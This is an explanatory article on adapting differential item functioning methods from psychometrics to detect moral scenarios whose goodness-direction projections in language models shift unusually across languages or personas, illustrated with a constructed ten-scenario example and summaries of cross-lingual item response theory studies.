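# Differential functioning of single moral scenarios in language models' internal representations

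## Goodness directions, moral scenarios and differential functioning

Differential item functioning is a term from educational testing for a question that works differently in two groups of people even when the groups are equally good at whatever the test measures. For example, a reading question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, however well they read. A similar problem arises when researchers measure how large language models, the programs behind chatbots, represent right and wrong. The researchers give a model short moral scenarios, record the numbers it computes internally for each one, and reduce those numbers to a single score for goodness. They can then repeat the measurement in another language, or after telling the model to answer as a conservative or as a citizen of some other country. Most scenarios may keep their positions relative to one another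 while one shifts, and test makers' methods offer a way to find the one that shifted.

Psychologists have asked people to rate a scenario in which someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. Suppose that in English a model scores this act about as low as other humiliating acts, but that in a second language it scores the act as close to harmless while the others stay low. The translator may have chosen a verb for trimming a beard, with no hint of force. Or the translation may be fine and the model may have misread a word. Models can miss a change of meaning that people catch. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes an English version of the beard scenario in which changing one letter turns "shame" into "shave", and so an insult into a service. In the same experiment, human raters gave an average of 2.56 to a person who pays off debts before buying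 things for themselves, and −0.32 to one who pays off debts before buying food for their children. The OpenAI model's ratings were 3.7 and 3.81, respectively. It is also possible that there was no error, and that the act really is presented as less serious in the texts from which the model learned the second language. The odd score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

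### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation or, in many papers, the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model central to the experiments in *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), the list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture a text as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token because the model's answer comes from there, as Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) explain in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Some average the activations over all the tokens instead.

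A goodness direction is a direction in this space along which texts about good acts and texts about bad acts separate. The simplest way to get one is the difference in means. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, took 48 sentences about morally good actions and 48 about bad ones, averaged the activations of each set, and subtracted the bad average from the good:

v = mean(**h** of good texts) − mean(**h** of bad texts)

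The result for each layer is an arrow from the middle of the bad cloud of points to the middle of the good one.

Principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. *Representation Engineering* (2023) recommends pairing texts that are alike except for the concept of interest, subtracting one activation from the other within each pair, and taking the first principal component of the differences. Typically, 5 to 128 texts are enough. The older MoralDirection method, from *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), also takes a first principal component. The axis of greatest variation is not necessarily a moral one, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

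A trained linear probe needs labels. Training adjusts one weight for each entry of the activation until the weighted sum separates the two kinds of labelled text, and the list of weights is the direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, builds directions this way, although those probes separate moral from neutral text, not good from bad. Each probe has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training texts, so many different directions could separate the texts. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrains every probe on 200 resampled versions of the data and treats a direction as stable only if retraining barely changes it.

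Difference-in-means and logistic regression can give different goodness directions for the same model. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, may tilt the direction to cancel other variation in the texts, such as differences in formality. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes this point about truth rather than goodness, and reports that difference-in-means directions classify about as accurately as trained probes while having more causal influence on the model's outputs. A scenario could therefore look unusual on one goodness direction and ordinary on another, so it seems prudent to compute both before drawing conclusions from the result.

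Whatever the method, the last step is the same. Researchers divide the direction by its own length, which gives a vector **w** of length one, and multiply it entry by entry with the scenario's activation **h**:

score = **w** · **h** = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, with ‖**w**‖ = 1

This number is the projection. In two dimensions, if **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (2, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. A scenario with **h** = (−1, −2) has a projection of −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2, so it lies on the bad side. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. Kozlowski and colleagues, who place single words on axes such as good–bad, also divide by the length of **h**, which is a sensible precaution in case activations are generally longer under one persona or in one language.

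Cho and colleagues projected 464 scenarios that people had already rated for morality, and found significant correlations between the projections and the average human ratings. That is decent evidence that the score follows moral judgment, but it doesn't show that the score follows *only* moral judgment. When Liga and colleagues added a single direction to the last-token activation, it shifted moral verdicts, verdicts on manners and prudence, and even descriptions in which nobody's conduct was at issue, in all 14 models they tested. The "goodness direction" may therefore be a direction for favourable evaluation of any kind. The construct, meaning the property the measure should capture, is accordingly moral goodness *as the model represents it*, which could be broader than what people have in mind.

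Cho and colleagues put grammatical errors into English moral sentences and projected the sentences onto a morality direction and a grammaticality direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer where the two sets of projections were most alike (a correlation of 0.75), moral content shifted the grammaticality scores, but grammatical errors did not shift the morality scores. This is mildly reassuring for translated scenarios, because it suggests that clumsy phrasing alone may not shift a moral projection, at least in English and in that model. The result does not cover translation errors that change a scenario's meaning, such as a wrong verb.

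### Equal standing

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give the standard definition, under which an item functions differentially when its distribution of responses differs between groups *for respondents at the same level of the construct*. If 70% of pupils at one school solve a fractions problem and 50% at another do, the problem may still be sound, because the pupils at the first school may be better at mathematics. Testers call this difference impact. To check for differential functioning, they compare pupils at the same level, for instance those with the same score on the rest of the test. If 60% of such pupils solve the problem at one school and 40% at the other, the problem functions differentially.

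*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the rule to language models' answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The analysis sorts 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into bands of similar refusal ability and compares the two groups within each band, so one developer's models being safer overall doesn't count as differential functioning.

With goodness projections, a scenario corresponds to a test question and a condition corresponds to a group. A condition is the language, stated culture or persona under which researchers present the scenario. Differential functioning means that a scenario scores higher or lower in one condition than its standing on the underlying trait predicts. If the other scenarios all score three points lower in Hindi than in English, a three-point drop in the beard scenario fits a condition-wide shift, but a nine-point drop would be worth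 investigating. To separate differential functioning from condition-wide shifts, researchers need anchor scenarios, which they assume work alike in all conditions and use to put the conditions on one scale.

One part of the analogy takes some work. A school test has hundreds of pupils in each group, while one model reading one scenario in one language yields a single projection. Researchers can get more respondents by running many models, with each model's projections rescaled to a common unit, or by running one model under many wordings of the prompt. Having several respondents also makes it possible to tell apart the two forms that differential functioning takes. Wallin and Huang write the gap between two groups, at trait level θ, as

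Δ(θ) = δ + γθ

The gap is measured in log odds for a test question with right and wrong answers. For projections, it can be measured in score points, and θ can be a model's average standing on the anchor scenarios.

Differential functioning is *uniform* when γ is zero and δ is not, so the gap is the same at every level. Suppose thirty models read the beard scenario in English and in Hindi, and the scenario's projection is two points higher in Hindi at every standing. A mistranslated verb could well produce that pattern.

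Differential functioning is *non-uniform* when γ is not zero, so the gap depends on the model's level θ. For example, if δ = 0 and γ = −1, models at the average level (θ = 0) show no gap, those at θ = 2 score the scenario two points lower in Hindi, and those at θ = −2 score it two points higher. These gaps may nearly cancel when averaged over all the models, and a check based only on averages would then miss them.

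A flagged scenario is one that a detection procedure marks, whatever the cause. A flag is a reason for someone to review the content, which for the beard scenario would mean asking a fluent speaker to read the translation. Wallin and Huang stress that a flag does not mean an item is biased or unfair.

### Measurement invariance

Behind the question about single items stands a more general property. Measurement invariance holds when a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, quote the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

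F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every value y and every group g

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the construct, and F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a score falls at or below a given value. In words, once the true standing on the construct is known, also knowing the group does not help predict the score. A common simplification treats the score on item i as a linear function of the construct plus noise, Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. A group difference in the intercept α corresponds to uniform differential functioning, and a group difference in the slope λ corresponds to non-uniform differential functioning.

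For a whole test, X stands for all the item scores together, so invariance holds or fails for the whole set. One bad scenario in a hundred is enough to break it, but the failure doesn't show which scenario is responsible. The average score can also hide problems, because it may hardly change when two scenarios go wrong in opposite ways. Analysis of differential functioning examines the items one at a time. When invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues write, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. The same two explanations are possible for a single sentence such as the beard scenario.

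### The moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, sorts moral concerns into a few domains. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes the original five as care (protecting the vulnerable), fairness (sustaining cooperation), loyalty (binding groups together), authority (ordering hierarchy) and purity, also called sanctity. Later work added liberty, and a more recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality; *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) uses the revised six-foundation questionnaire. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding ones. In Norway, 1,282 human respondents scored 5 to 7 points lower on the binding foundations than on the individualizing ones, on scales from 6 to 36. Many scenarios involve more than one foundation;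 shaming an elder, for example, violates both care and authority.

### What there is to find out

The practical problem has three parts. The first is detecting which scenarios function differentially in a given condition, after accounting for the condition-wide shift and ordinary noise. The second is determining whether the flagged scenarios cluster in particular foundations, such as purity and authority. Wallin and Huang warn that if the matching variable leaves out a relevant dimension of the construct, items can appear to function differently when a model with more dimensions would show no differential functioning. For example, if scenarios in two languages are matched on overall goodness but the model gives purity more weight in one of them, a whole group of purity scenarios could be flagged even if every translation is sound. The third part is deciding which flagged scenarios to remove.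 Dropping a mistranslated scenario should improve the measure, but dropping one that reflects a real difference in values hides that difference.

No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on goodness projections, but a search of preprints in December 2026 found studies that had run parts of it. The closest is by Kozlowski and colleagues, who trained morality probes on uncontroversial actions with no persona, then applied them to 300 contested actions, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership, while the model answered as a liberal or as a conservative. The ratings, taken from hidden states, leaned toward the persona's politics. The study has a fixed direction and several conditions, but it doesn't test each action against anchor scenarios. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, also work with hidden states and compare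 them with questionnaire data from 272 Taiwanese students, but their directions represent traits such as empathy and loneliness.

The other parts come from studies of models' answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for differential functioning on translated mathematics and knowledge questions. On moral questions, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that the judgments of 13 models diverged substantially across six languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) examines single scenarios, measuring the spread of each of 24 vignettes' average acceptability ratings across nine languages. The spread did not differ between the 15 vignettes whose moral reading should depend on a society's institutions and the 9 controls. But the spread of raw ratings mixes impact with differential functioning. A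 vignette with a wide spread may be working differently in one language, or the models may rate everything more harshly in that language.

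## A worked example with ten scenarios in two languages

We made up the ten scenarios in the table below and their scores. The scores represent what a researcher might get by giving one model each scenario in English and in a second language, B, and projecting its activations onto a goodness direction. Each score in language B equals 0.8 times the English score plus 0.1, except that scenario 7, about contradicting one's father in public, scores 0.5 lower than this formula gives. Because we know that scenario 7 is the one that functions differently, we can check which methods detect it.

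| No. | Scenario | Foundation | English | Language B | Difference | Residual, all ten fitted | Residual, refitted without 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulling a child out of a river | care | 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | Beating a dog for fun | care | −0.9 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | Mocking a disabled classmate | care | −0.7 | −0.46 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | Sharing a prize equally with a partner | fairness | 0.7 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
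| 5 | Jumping a queue | fairness | −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 6 | Standing by a friend in trouble | loyalty | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 7 | Contradicting one's father in public | authority | −0.1 | −0.48 | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 8 | Standing up when a teacher enters | authority | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | Wearing muddy shoes in a temple | purity | −0.3 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
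| 10 | Fasting for a day | purity | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |

### From raw differences to a line

Subtracting the English score from the language B score is an unreliable way to find faulty scenarios. Scenario 7 has the largest difference, −0.38, but scenario 2 has the next largest, 0.28, and is sound. A researcher who reviewed every scenario that moved by 0.2 or more would review four, three of them sound. Those three moved because language B compresses the whole scale and shifts it up slightly, which changes the scores of very bad acts the most. Subtraction can also hide a fault. If scenario 2 had come out 0.28 too low in language B, it would have scored −0.90, the same as in English.

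It's better to compare each scenario's score with the score expected from the other scenarios. Least squares fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the ten points. Because the English scores average zero, the slope is the sum of the products of the paired scores divided by the sum of the squared English scores, 2.69 / 3.30 = 0.815, and the intercept is the average score in language B, 0.05. A scenario's residual is its actual score minus the score on the line. It is about −0.45 for scenario 7 and about +0.05 for each of the nine sound scenarios.

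The sound scenarios have slightly positive residuals because including scenario 7 lowers the fitted line. Refitting the line to the other nine scenarios gives a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1. Scenario 7 then has a residual of −0.5, and the others have residuals of zero.

Refitting matters more when the faulty scenario is at an end of the scale, because it can tilt the line as well as lower it. If scenario 2 had the same fault of −0.5, its residual in the first fit would have been only −0.33, and scenario 3, which has no fault, would have had a residual of about +0.15.

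The reasoning behind the line can be written as a model. For scenario i in language B,

yᵢ = α + βθᵢ + dᵢ + eᵢ

Here θᵢ is the scenario's standing on the goodness scale, for which the English projection serves as the estimate. The numbers α and β belong to the language, dᵢ is the differential functioning of this one scenario, and eᵢ is noise. Subtracting θᵢ from both sides splits the difference in projection into a language-wide part and a scenario-specific part:

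yᵢ − θᵢ = [α + (β − 1)θᵢ] + dᵢ + eᵢ

For scenario 7, the language-wide part is 0.1 + (−0.2)(−0.1) = 0.12 and the specific part is −0.5, for a total of −0.38. For scenario 2, the language-wide part is 0.1 + (−0.2)(−0.9) = 0.28 and the specific part is 0.

The split assumes that most scenarios work the same way in both languages. The same ten scores fit equally well with α = −0.4, in which case scenario 7 is sound and the other nine are all 0.5 too high. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that models of this kind for yes/no items have the same ambiguity, which more data cannot remove. When most scenarios have shifted, the method can flag the wrong ones.

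### One goodness direction or one per language

The example so far does not specify where the goodness direction came from. The researcher could use one direction for both languages, or find a separate one for each language using good and bad texts in that language.

With a common direction **w**, α and β both have a geometric meaning. If changing the language adds the same vector **ℓ** to every activation, every projection shifts by α = **w** · **ℓ**. Some evidence suggests that languages differ in roughly this way. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for switching a model's output language by altering its activations, found that simple difference vectors did better than more elaborate statistical methods, which suggests that they capture a language's direction well. A slope β below one means that good and bad texts lie closer together along **w** in language B, which is also plausible, at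 least for languages with little training data. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar et al., 2026), which studied directions for sentiment rather than morality, found that vectors derived from English were too large for the more compact representations of such languages.

If each language has its own direction, scores in the two languages no longer share a zero point or a unit. The regression still works because α and β absorb the change of scale, but their values are not evidence that language B makes everything sound milder. The researcher can compare a scenario only with other scenarios in the same language.

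The choice of direction can also change the residual. In a two-dimensional example, the common direction is (1, 0) and language B's own direction is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, is 0.8. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports about the same figure for directions that represent a text's topic in different languages. If scenario 7 lies (−0.5, 0.67) away from where the other scenarios would put it, it is 0.5 too low on the common direction. On language B's own direction, the gap is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.67, which is about zero, so the anomaly disappears.

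Either answer could be wrong. The common direction may pick up something that goes along with goodness in English but not in language B. Language B's own direction may come from texts with the same translation fault as scenario 7, so that the direction itself includes the fault. A technique from *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) would help here. It averages the directions from all the other languages, then splits the target language's own direction into a shared part that lies along this average and a residual part. For figurative language, the shared part contributed to steering the model's output. Applied to goodness, the split would show that scenario 7 has a gap of −0.5 on the shared part and +0.67 on the residual part, which cancel when only the combined direction is used.

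### Who takes the test

The example has a single test-taker. A researcher can add more models or more wordings of each scenario, but the two answer different questions.

In design A, the test-takers are many models, or one model under many personas, and each reads every scenario in both languages. For each scenario, the researcher compares the scores in the two languages among test-takers with the same overall score. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses this design with about 100 models' answers to translated questions.

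If the overall score is a plain average of the projections, it measures how favourably a model scores acts in general. The ten English projections average zero, and they would still average zero if the model separated good from bad half as sharply. If the researcher first reverses the sign of the bad scenarios' projections, as researchers do with negatively worded questions in questionnaires, the English average becomes 0.5 and measures how sharply the model separates good from bad. Two models can match on one of these scores and differ on the other. Either score should exclude the scenario being examined, because its own projection would otherwise affect which comparison group is used.

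Design A also has fewer independent test-takers than it appears to. Each model appears once per language, so its two scores are related, and models from one developer can be near-duplicates. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports psychological questionnaire results for nine models, among which Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile. Standard errors should therefore be calculated with the model, or even the model family, as the unit.

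In design B, the researcher writes several paraphrases of each scenario in each language and tests one model on them. The paraphrase scores are repeated measurements of one test-taker. Averaging them within each language gives one point per scenario, with the English score on one axis and the language B score on the other, as in the constructed example.

Test makers have used this kind of picture since the 1970s. In psychometrician William Angoff's delta plot, each question is a point whose coordinates show how hard it was for each of two groups. Magis and Facon (2014) describe the steps in *deltaPlotR*. The tester converts each group's proportion of correct answers to a question into a difficulty score centred on 13, draws the long axis of the cloud of points, and flags questions whose perpendicular distance from that axis exceeds a limit, usually 1.5 units. A general difference in ability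 shifts the whole cloud without changing these distances. The method suits small samples because it doesn't depend on large-sample statistics.

Projections are continuous, so they don't need the conversion, and the limit of 1.5 doesn't apply to their scale. Fitting the long axis allows for noise in the scores from both languages, whereas least squares treats the English scores as exact. In the example, the long axis has a slope of 0.85. Scenario 7 lies 0.34 from it, and every other scenario lies within 0.08. Magis and Facon recommend deriving the limit from the scatter of the points, which gives 0.24 at the 5% level, so scenario 7 is flagged. Angoff expected a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 between comparable groups. Across the ten scenarios, the scores in the two languages correlate at 0.95, or at exactly 1 if scenario 7 is removed.

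When there are few scenarios, a faulty one can noticeably widen the scatter that sets the limit for flagging it. If the researcher divided the 5% by ten to allow for ten tests, the limit would rise to 0.341. Scenario 7, at 0.339, would then narrowly avoid being flagged, although the other nine lie exactly on a line. A common remedy in testing is to remove flagged questions and redraw the axis, but it couldn't help here because nothing would be flagged in the first round. Magis and Facon report that with small samples of respondents, no version of this remedy was clearly better than the scatter-based limit alone. Paraphrases can provide a standard that doesn't depend on the other scenarios.

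Design B can show only a shift, because it gives each scenario a single distance. Suppose the gap for scenario 7 depends on the model and equals −0.5 − 0.4θ, where θ is now the *model's* standing, measured from the average model. An average model scores the scenario 0.5 too low in language B. A model at θ = 1 scores it 0.9 too low, and a model at θ = −1 only 0.1 too low. A researcher who studied only the last model would probably call the scenario sound. More paraphrases would not correct this, because they would all come from a model with the same θ. Design A has test-takers at different levels, so it can also show the slope.

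### The standard tests, adapted to continuous scores

For design A, the natural test is a regression that researchers run separately for each scenario:

y = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG + e

G is 0 for English and 1 for language B, and θ is the test-taker's overall score on the other scenarios. The coefficient β₂ is the gap between the languages at θ = 0, and β₃ is how much that gap changes with each unit of θ. In the example above, β₂ = −0.5 and β₃ = −0.4. β₂ and β₃ correspond to δ and γ in Wallin and Huang's formula, so β₃ measures non-uniform functioning. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the same formula for yes/no items, with the log odds of a correct answer on the left. For continuous scores, the model is an ordinary linear regression, and an F test checks whether the terms with G improve the fit.

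Researchers already use linear models this way with people. *Impact of Vision Loss on Visual Function Among Elderly Residents*, a study of homes for the aged in India, regressed each questionnaire item's score on a demographic group such as age or gender, with estimated ability as a covariate, and then tested whether the gap between groups depended on ability. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) also represents non-uniform functioning in a linear factor model by adding the product of group and trait as a covariate. However, in simulations from Tasaki's *Detecting Differential Item Functioning Using the General Linear Model Framework* (2016), a linear-model test detected uniform bias fairly well but non-uniform bias somewhat poorly, so a β₃ close to zero is weak evidence that a gap is the same for all models.

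The Mantel–Haenszel test, perhaps the best-known alternative, sorts test-takers into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer within each band, then pools the results into one odds ratio. It was designed to find uniform differences and needs yes/no data, so a researcher would have to turn projections into verdicts, for instance by calling everything above zero good. That would work badly here because all ten scenarios get the same verdict in both languages, including scenario 7, whose projection moves from −0.1 to −0.48 with the faulty translation. With a sound translation, it would have moved from −0.1 to 0.02 and changed its verdict, so the yes/no data would have shown a difference for the sound translation but not for the faulty one.

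SIBTEST (Simultaneous Item Bias Test) adapts more easily because it compares average item scores, which make sense for projections as well as for right and wrong answers. It also uses bands, subtracting one group's average from the other's within each band and then taking a weighted average of the differences. A later version reverses the sign of the difference beyond the point where the two groups' curves cross, so that opposite gaps don't cancel. With a few dozen models, though, the bands would be nearly empty, and regression makes better use of the data.

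### Noise, size and the number of tests

Running the same text through a model twice gives the same activation, apart from rounding, so repetition says nothing about noise. Paraphrases do. Suppose the researcher has 20 paraphrases of each scenario in each language, and that the projections of one scenario's paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average in one language then has a standard error of 0.3/√20 = 0.067. The residual combines the errors of both languages, with the English one multiplied by the slope:

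√(0.067² + (0.8 × 0.067)²) = 0.086

Uncertainty about the line raises the standard error to about 0.09, which puts the residual of scenario 7 more than five standard errors from zero. With only four paraphrases, the standard error would be 0.20 and the residual would be about two and a half standard errors from zero. That would be enough for a single test but not for a survey of many scenarios.

These standard errors cover only differences in wording. If a translator chose the wrong verb and all 20 paraphrases in language B were based on that translation, the standard error could be small and the score could still be wrong. Several independent translations of the scenario would be a better check.

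A gap can be well established and still too small to matter, so testers also grade its size, usually as negligible, moderate or large. For Mantel–Haenszel, moderate starts at 1 and large at 1.5 on a rescaled log odds ratio. Cichrová and colleagues explain that, at the lower limit, if half of one group answers correctly at some ability level, about 39% of the other group does at that same level. Such limits are partly a matter of convention. For logistic regression, researchers have graded the improvement in fit (the change in R²) using limits of either 0.13 and 0.26 or 0.035 and 0.07, so a change of 0.10 is negligible by the first set and large by the second. Cichrová and colleagues revise the limits so that the methods agree, but only for yes/no items and two groups, so none of these numbers apply to projections.

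A reasonable unit for projections is the spread of the sound scenarios' scores in the same language. The other nine scores in language B have a standard deviation of 0.51, so the fault in scenario 7 is about one standard deviation. The fault is easier to picture as a change of rank. Contradicting one's father in public is the fifth-worst of the ten acts in English and the second-worst in language B, where it scores slightly below mocking a disabled classmate. Researchers should set their limit before they see the results.

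The last difficulty is that running many tests produces many false flags. With 200 scenarios in ten languages there are 2,000 statistical tests, and at the 5% level about 100 of them will raise a flag even if every scenario is sound. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes this point about ordinary tests, where a flag rate near 5% may consist largely of false alarms. Even if 50 of the 2,000 combinations are faulty and the test finds 40 of them, it also flags about 98 sound ones, so roughly seven flags in ten are false.

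The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* applies it to human respondents from several cultures, counting one comparison for each item in a question bank. With 2,000 tests, a test would need a p-value below 0.000025 to be flagged, and the correction would miss many real faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/2,000, and flags that test and all those before it. If it flags 40 tests, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.001, compared with 0.000025 under Bonferroni.

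This procedure relies on valid p-values. Chen and colleagues warn that the usual p-values are not guaranteed to be valid when researchers use the same data to pick the anchor scenarios and to test the rest. Choosing the anchors with half of the paraphrases and testing with the other half would reduce the problem. The tests are also not independent of one another if every language is compared with English. An unlucky set of English paraphrases for scenario 7 would make it look odd in all ten languages, and a researcher might mistake this for strong evidence. Comparing each language with the average of the others would make the results depend less on any one language's paraphrases.

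### Chinese and English answers, item by item

Shao and colleagues' questionnaire study used a similar procedure, but with models' answers instead of their hidden states. Nine models answered 157 questions from seven psychological questionnaires, including the 30-question Moral Foundations Questionnaire, five times each in Chinese and English. For each question, Shao and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the language and their interaction. They also averaged the matched differences between the Chinese and English answers and controlled the false discovery rate.

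On average, switching to Chinese raised the scores for purity, loyalty and authority and lowered those for fairness. The effects were concentrated in a subset of the questions and varied from model to model. Shao and colleagues state that this analysis is not a conventional test of differential item functioning, which would adjust for an underlying trait.

The regression does not include θ, the model's standing on the trait. If an authority question gets higher answers in Chinese, the regression therefore does not show whether the question changed its meaning or only rose along with all the other authority questions. In the ten-scenario example, the average matched difference is the "Difference" column of the table, where scenario 2 has a value of 0.28 even though it is sound. The interaction term between model and language does not test for non-uniform functioning either. It shows that the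 language gap differs between models, but not that the gap grows or shrinks with their standing on the trait. One could add each model's score on the remaining questions of the same foundation, but with nine models, two of them nearly alike, the estimate would be rough.

When Shao and colleagues rephrased the instructions, answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire changed more than answers to any of the other six questionnaires. They ran the two versions about two months apart, so changes to the models may explain part of this. Even so, it would be unwise to attribute a difference between languages on a moral question to language before comparing it with the difference between two wordings in one language.

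After up to five attempts, the models had still given no usable answer to 17.2% of the questions in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Loyalty (26.7%) and purity (21.7%) had some of the highest rates of missing answers. A matched difference needs a valid answer in both languages, so for these foundations it reflects only the remaining questions and models. Projections avoid this problem because a model computes an activation for every scenario it reads, including those it would refuse to judge.

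## Choosing comparison scenarios, with 102 models tested on translated questions

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Ruchira Dhar, Qiwei Peng and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen used about a hundred models as test-takers, compared with only nine in the study by Shao and colleagues. They used the models' answers, not their hidden states, to look for mathematics and general-knowledge questions that become unusually hard or easy in translation. Before they could test any question, they had to decide which other questions to trust as a basis for comparison. A researcher who compares moral scenarios across languages has to make the same decision.

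### The translated tests

For the mathematics test, 102 models each answered 250 school problems from the Multilingual GSM benchmark in 11 languages. For the knowledge test, 103 models each answered 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. Global MMLU covers six domains, including medicine, business and the humanities. All the models are openly available and have fewer than 20 billion parameters.

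Dhar and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong and fit the simplest model in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school tests:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both in logits, the unit of log odds. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

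They fit this equation separately in each language, so a question has one difficulty in English and another in Swahili. Each fit has its own zero point, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. To link them, Dhar and colleagues rank the questions by difficulty in every language and use the quarter whose ranks vary least as anchors. In the mathematics test, this gives 63 anchors and leaves 187 questions to test. The standard deviation of a question's rank ranges from 2.8 places out of 250 for the steadiest question to 91.8 for the least steady.

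A question's shift is its change in difficulty from English, corrected for the change in the anchors. In its simplest form, the correction is a subtraction:

shift = (b in Swahili − b in English) − average of the same difference over the anchors

If the anchors are on average 0.8 logits harder in Swahili and a question is 2.0 logits harder, that question's shift is 1.2 logits. Dhar and colleagues compare each shift with its standard error and control the false discovery rate at 5%.

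On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics questions and 31.8% of the tested knowledge questions shifted significantly in a given language. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in knowledge. Across both tests, the shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, and by about 38 points for the flagged questions alone.

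Swahili was the most frequent outlier. It tied with Telugu for the highest rate in mathematics (63%) and had the highest rate in knowledge (69%), where the other five languages ranged from 21% to 27%. Without Swahili, the average for knowledge would be 24%.

Some of these shifts probably come from faulty translations. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that the German version of one Multilingual GSM problem turned a discount on "every second glass" into a discount on each additional glass, even though human translators had prepared the test. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from MMLU's moral scenarios, where the answer options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical in Slovenian. That fault would not affect a goodness projection, which uses only the scenario, but a mistranslated scenario would.

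The results by subject are harder to interpret because two measures of stability give opposite answers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable than others, because the languages agree more closely on which science questions are hard. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.647 for science and medicine and 0.564 for the other domains. Yet of the six domains, science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest share of flagged questions, at 45.1%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5%. Both results can be true, because when questions differ widely in difficulty, a question's difficulty can change a lot between languages without changing its rank. The test used to flag questions is also more sensitive for those that about half the models get right. A researcher comparing the stability of purity and care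 scenarios could likewise get opposite answers from ranks and flags, and should report both.

Dhar and colleagues also checked whether half of the questions could rank the models in the same way as the full test. They chose the questions whose difficulty was closest to the middle of the ability scale. For models that they had left out when choosing the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.972 in mathematics and 1.000 in knowledge, compared with about 0.96 and 0.70 for questions chosen at random. When they chose the questions in one language and ranked the models in another, the correlations were 0.949 and 0.877. The ranking of the models can therefore stay almost the same while nearly half of the individual questions shift, so a high correlation between total scores is not evidence that each scenario is sound.

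The study's results may not extend to larger models, which might find different questions hard. Both tests were originally written in English, and four of the seven languages in the knowledge test are European, so agreement may look higher than it would in a more varied set. Dhar and colleagues tested only for shifts in difficulty, which leaves non-uniform functioning untested. They also fitted a statistical model that includes each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong from weak language models, but agreement between languages on discrimination was so low (W = 0.185 in mathematics) that no set of questions could serve as anchors for it.

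### Why anchors are necessary

Suppose that switching to Swahili changes every model's ability by μ and the difficulty of question j by δⱼ. The log odds that model i answers correctly are then

(θᵢ + μ) − (bⱼ + δⱼ)

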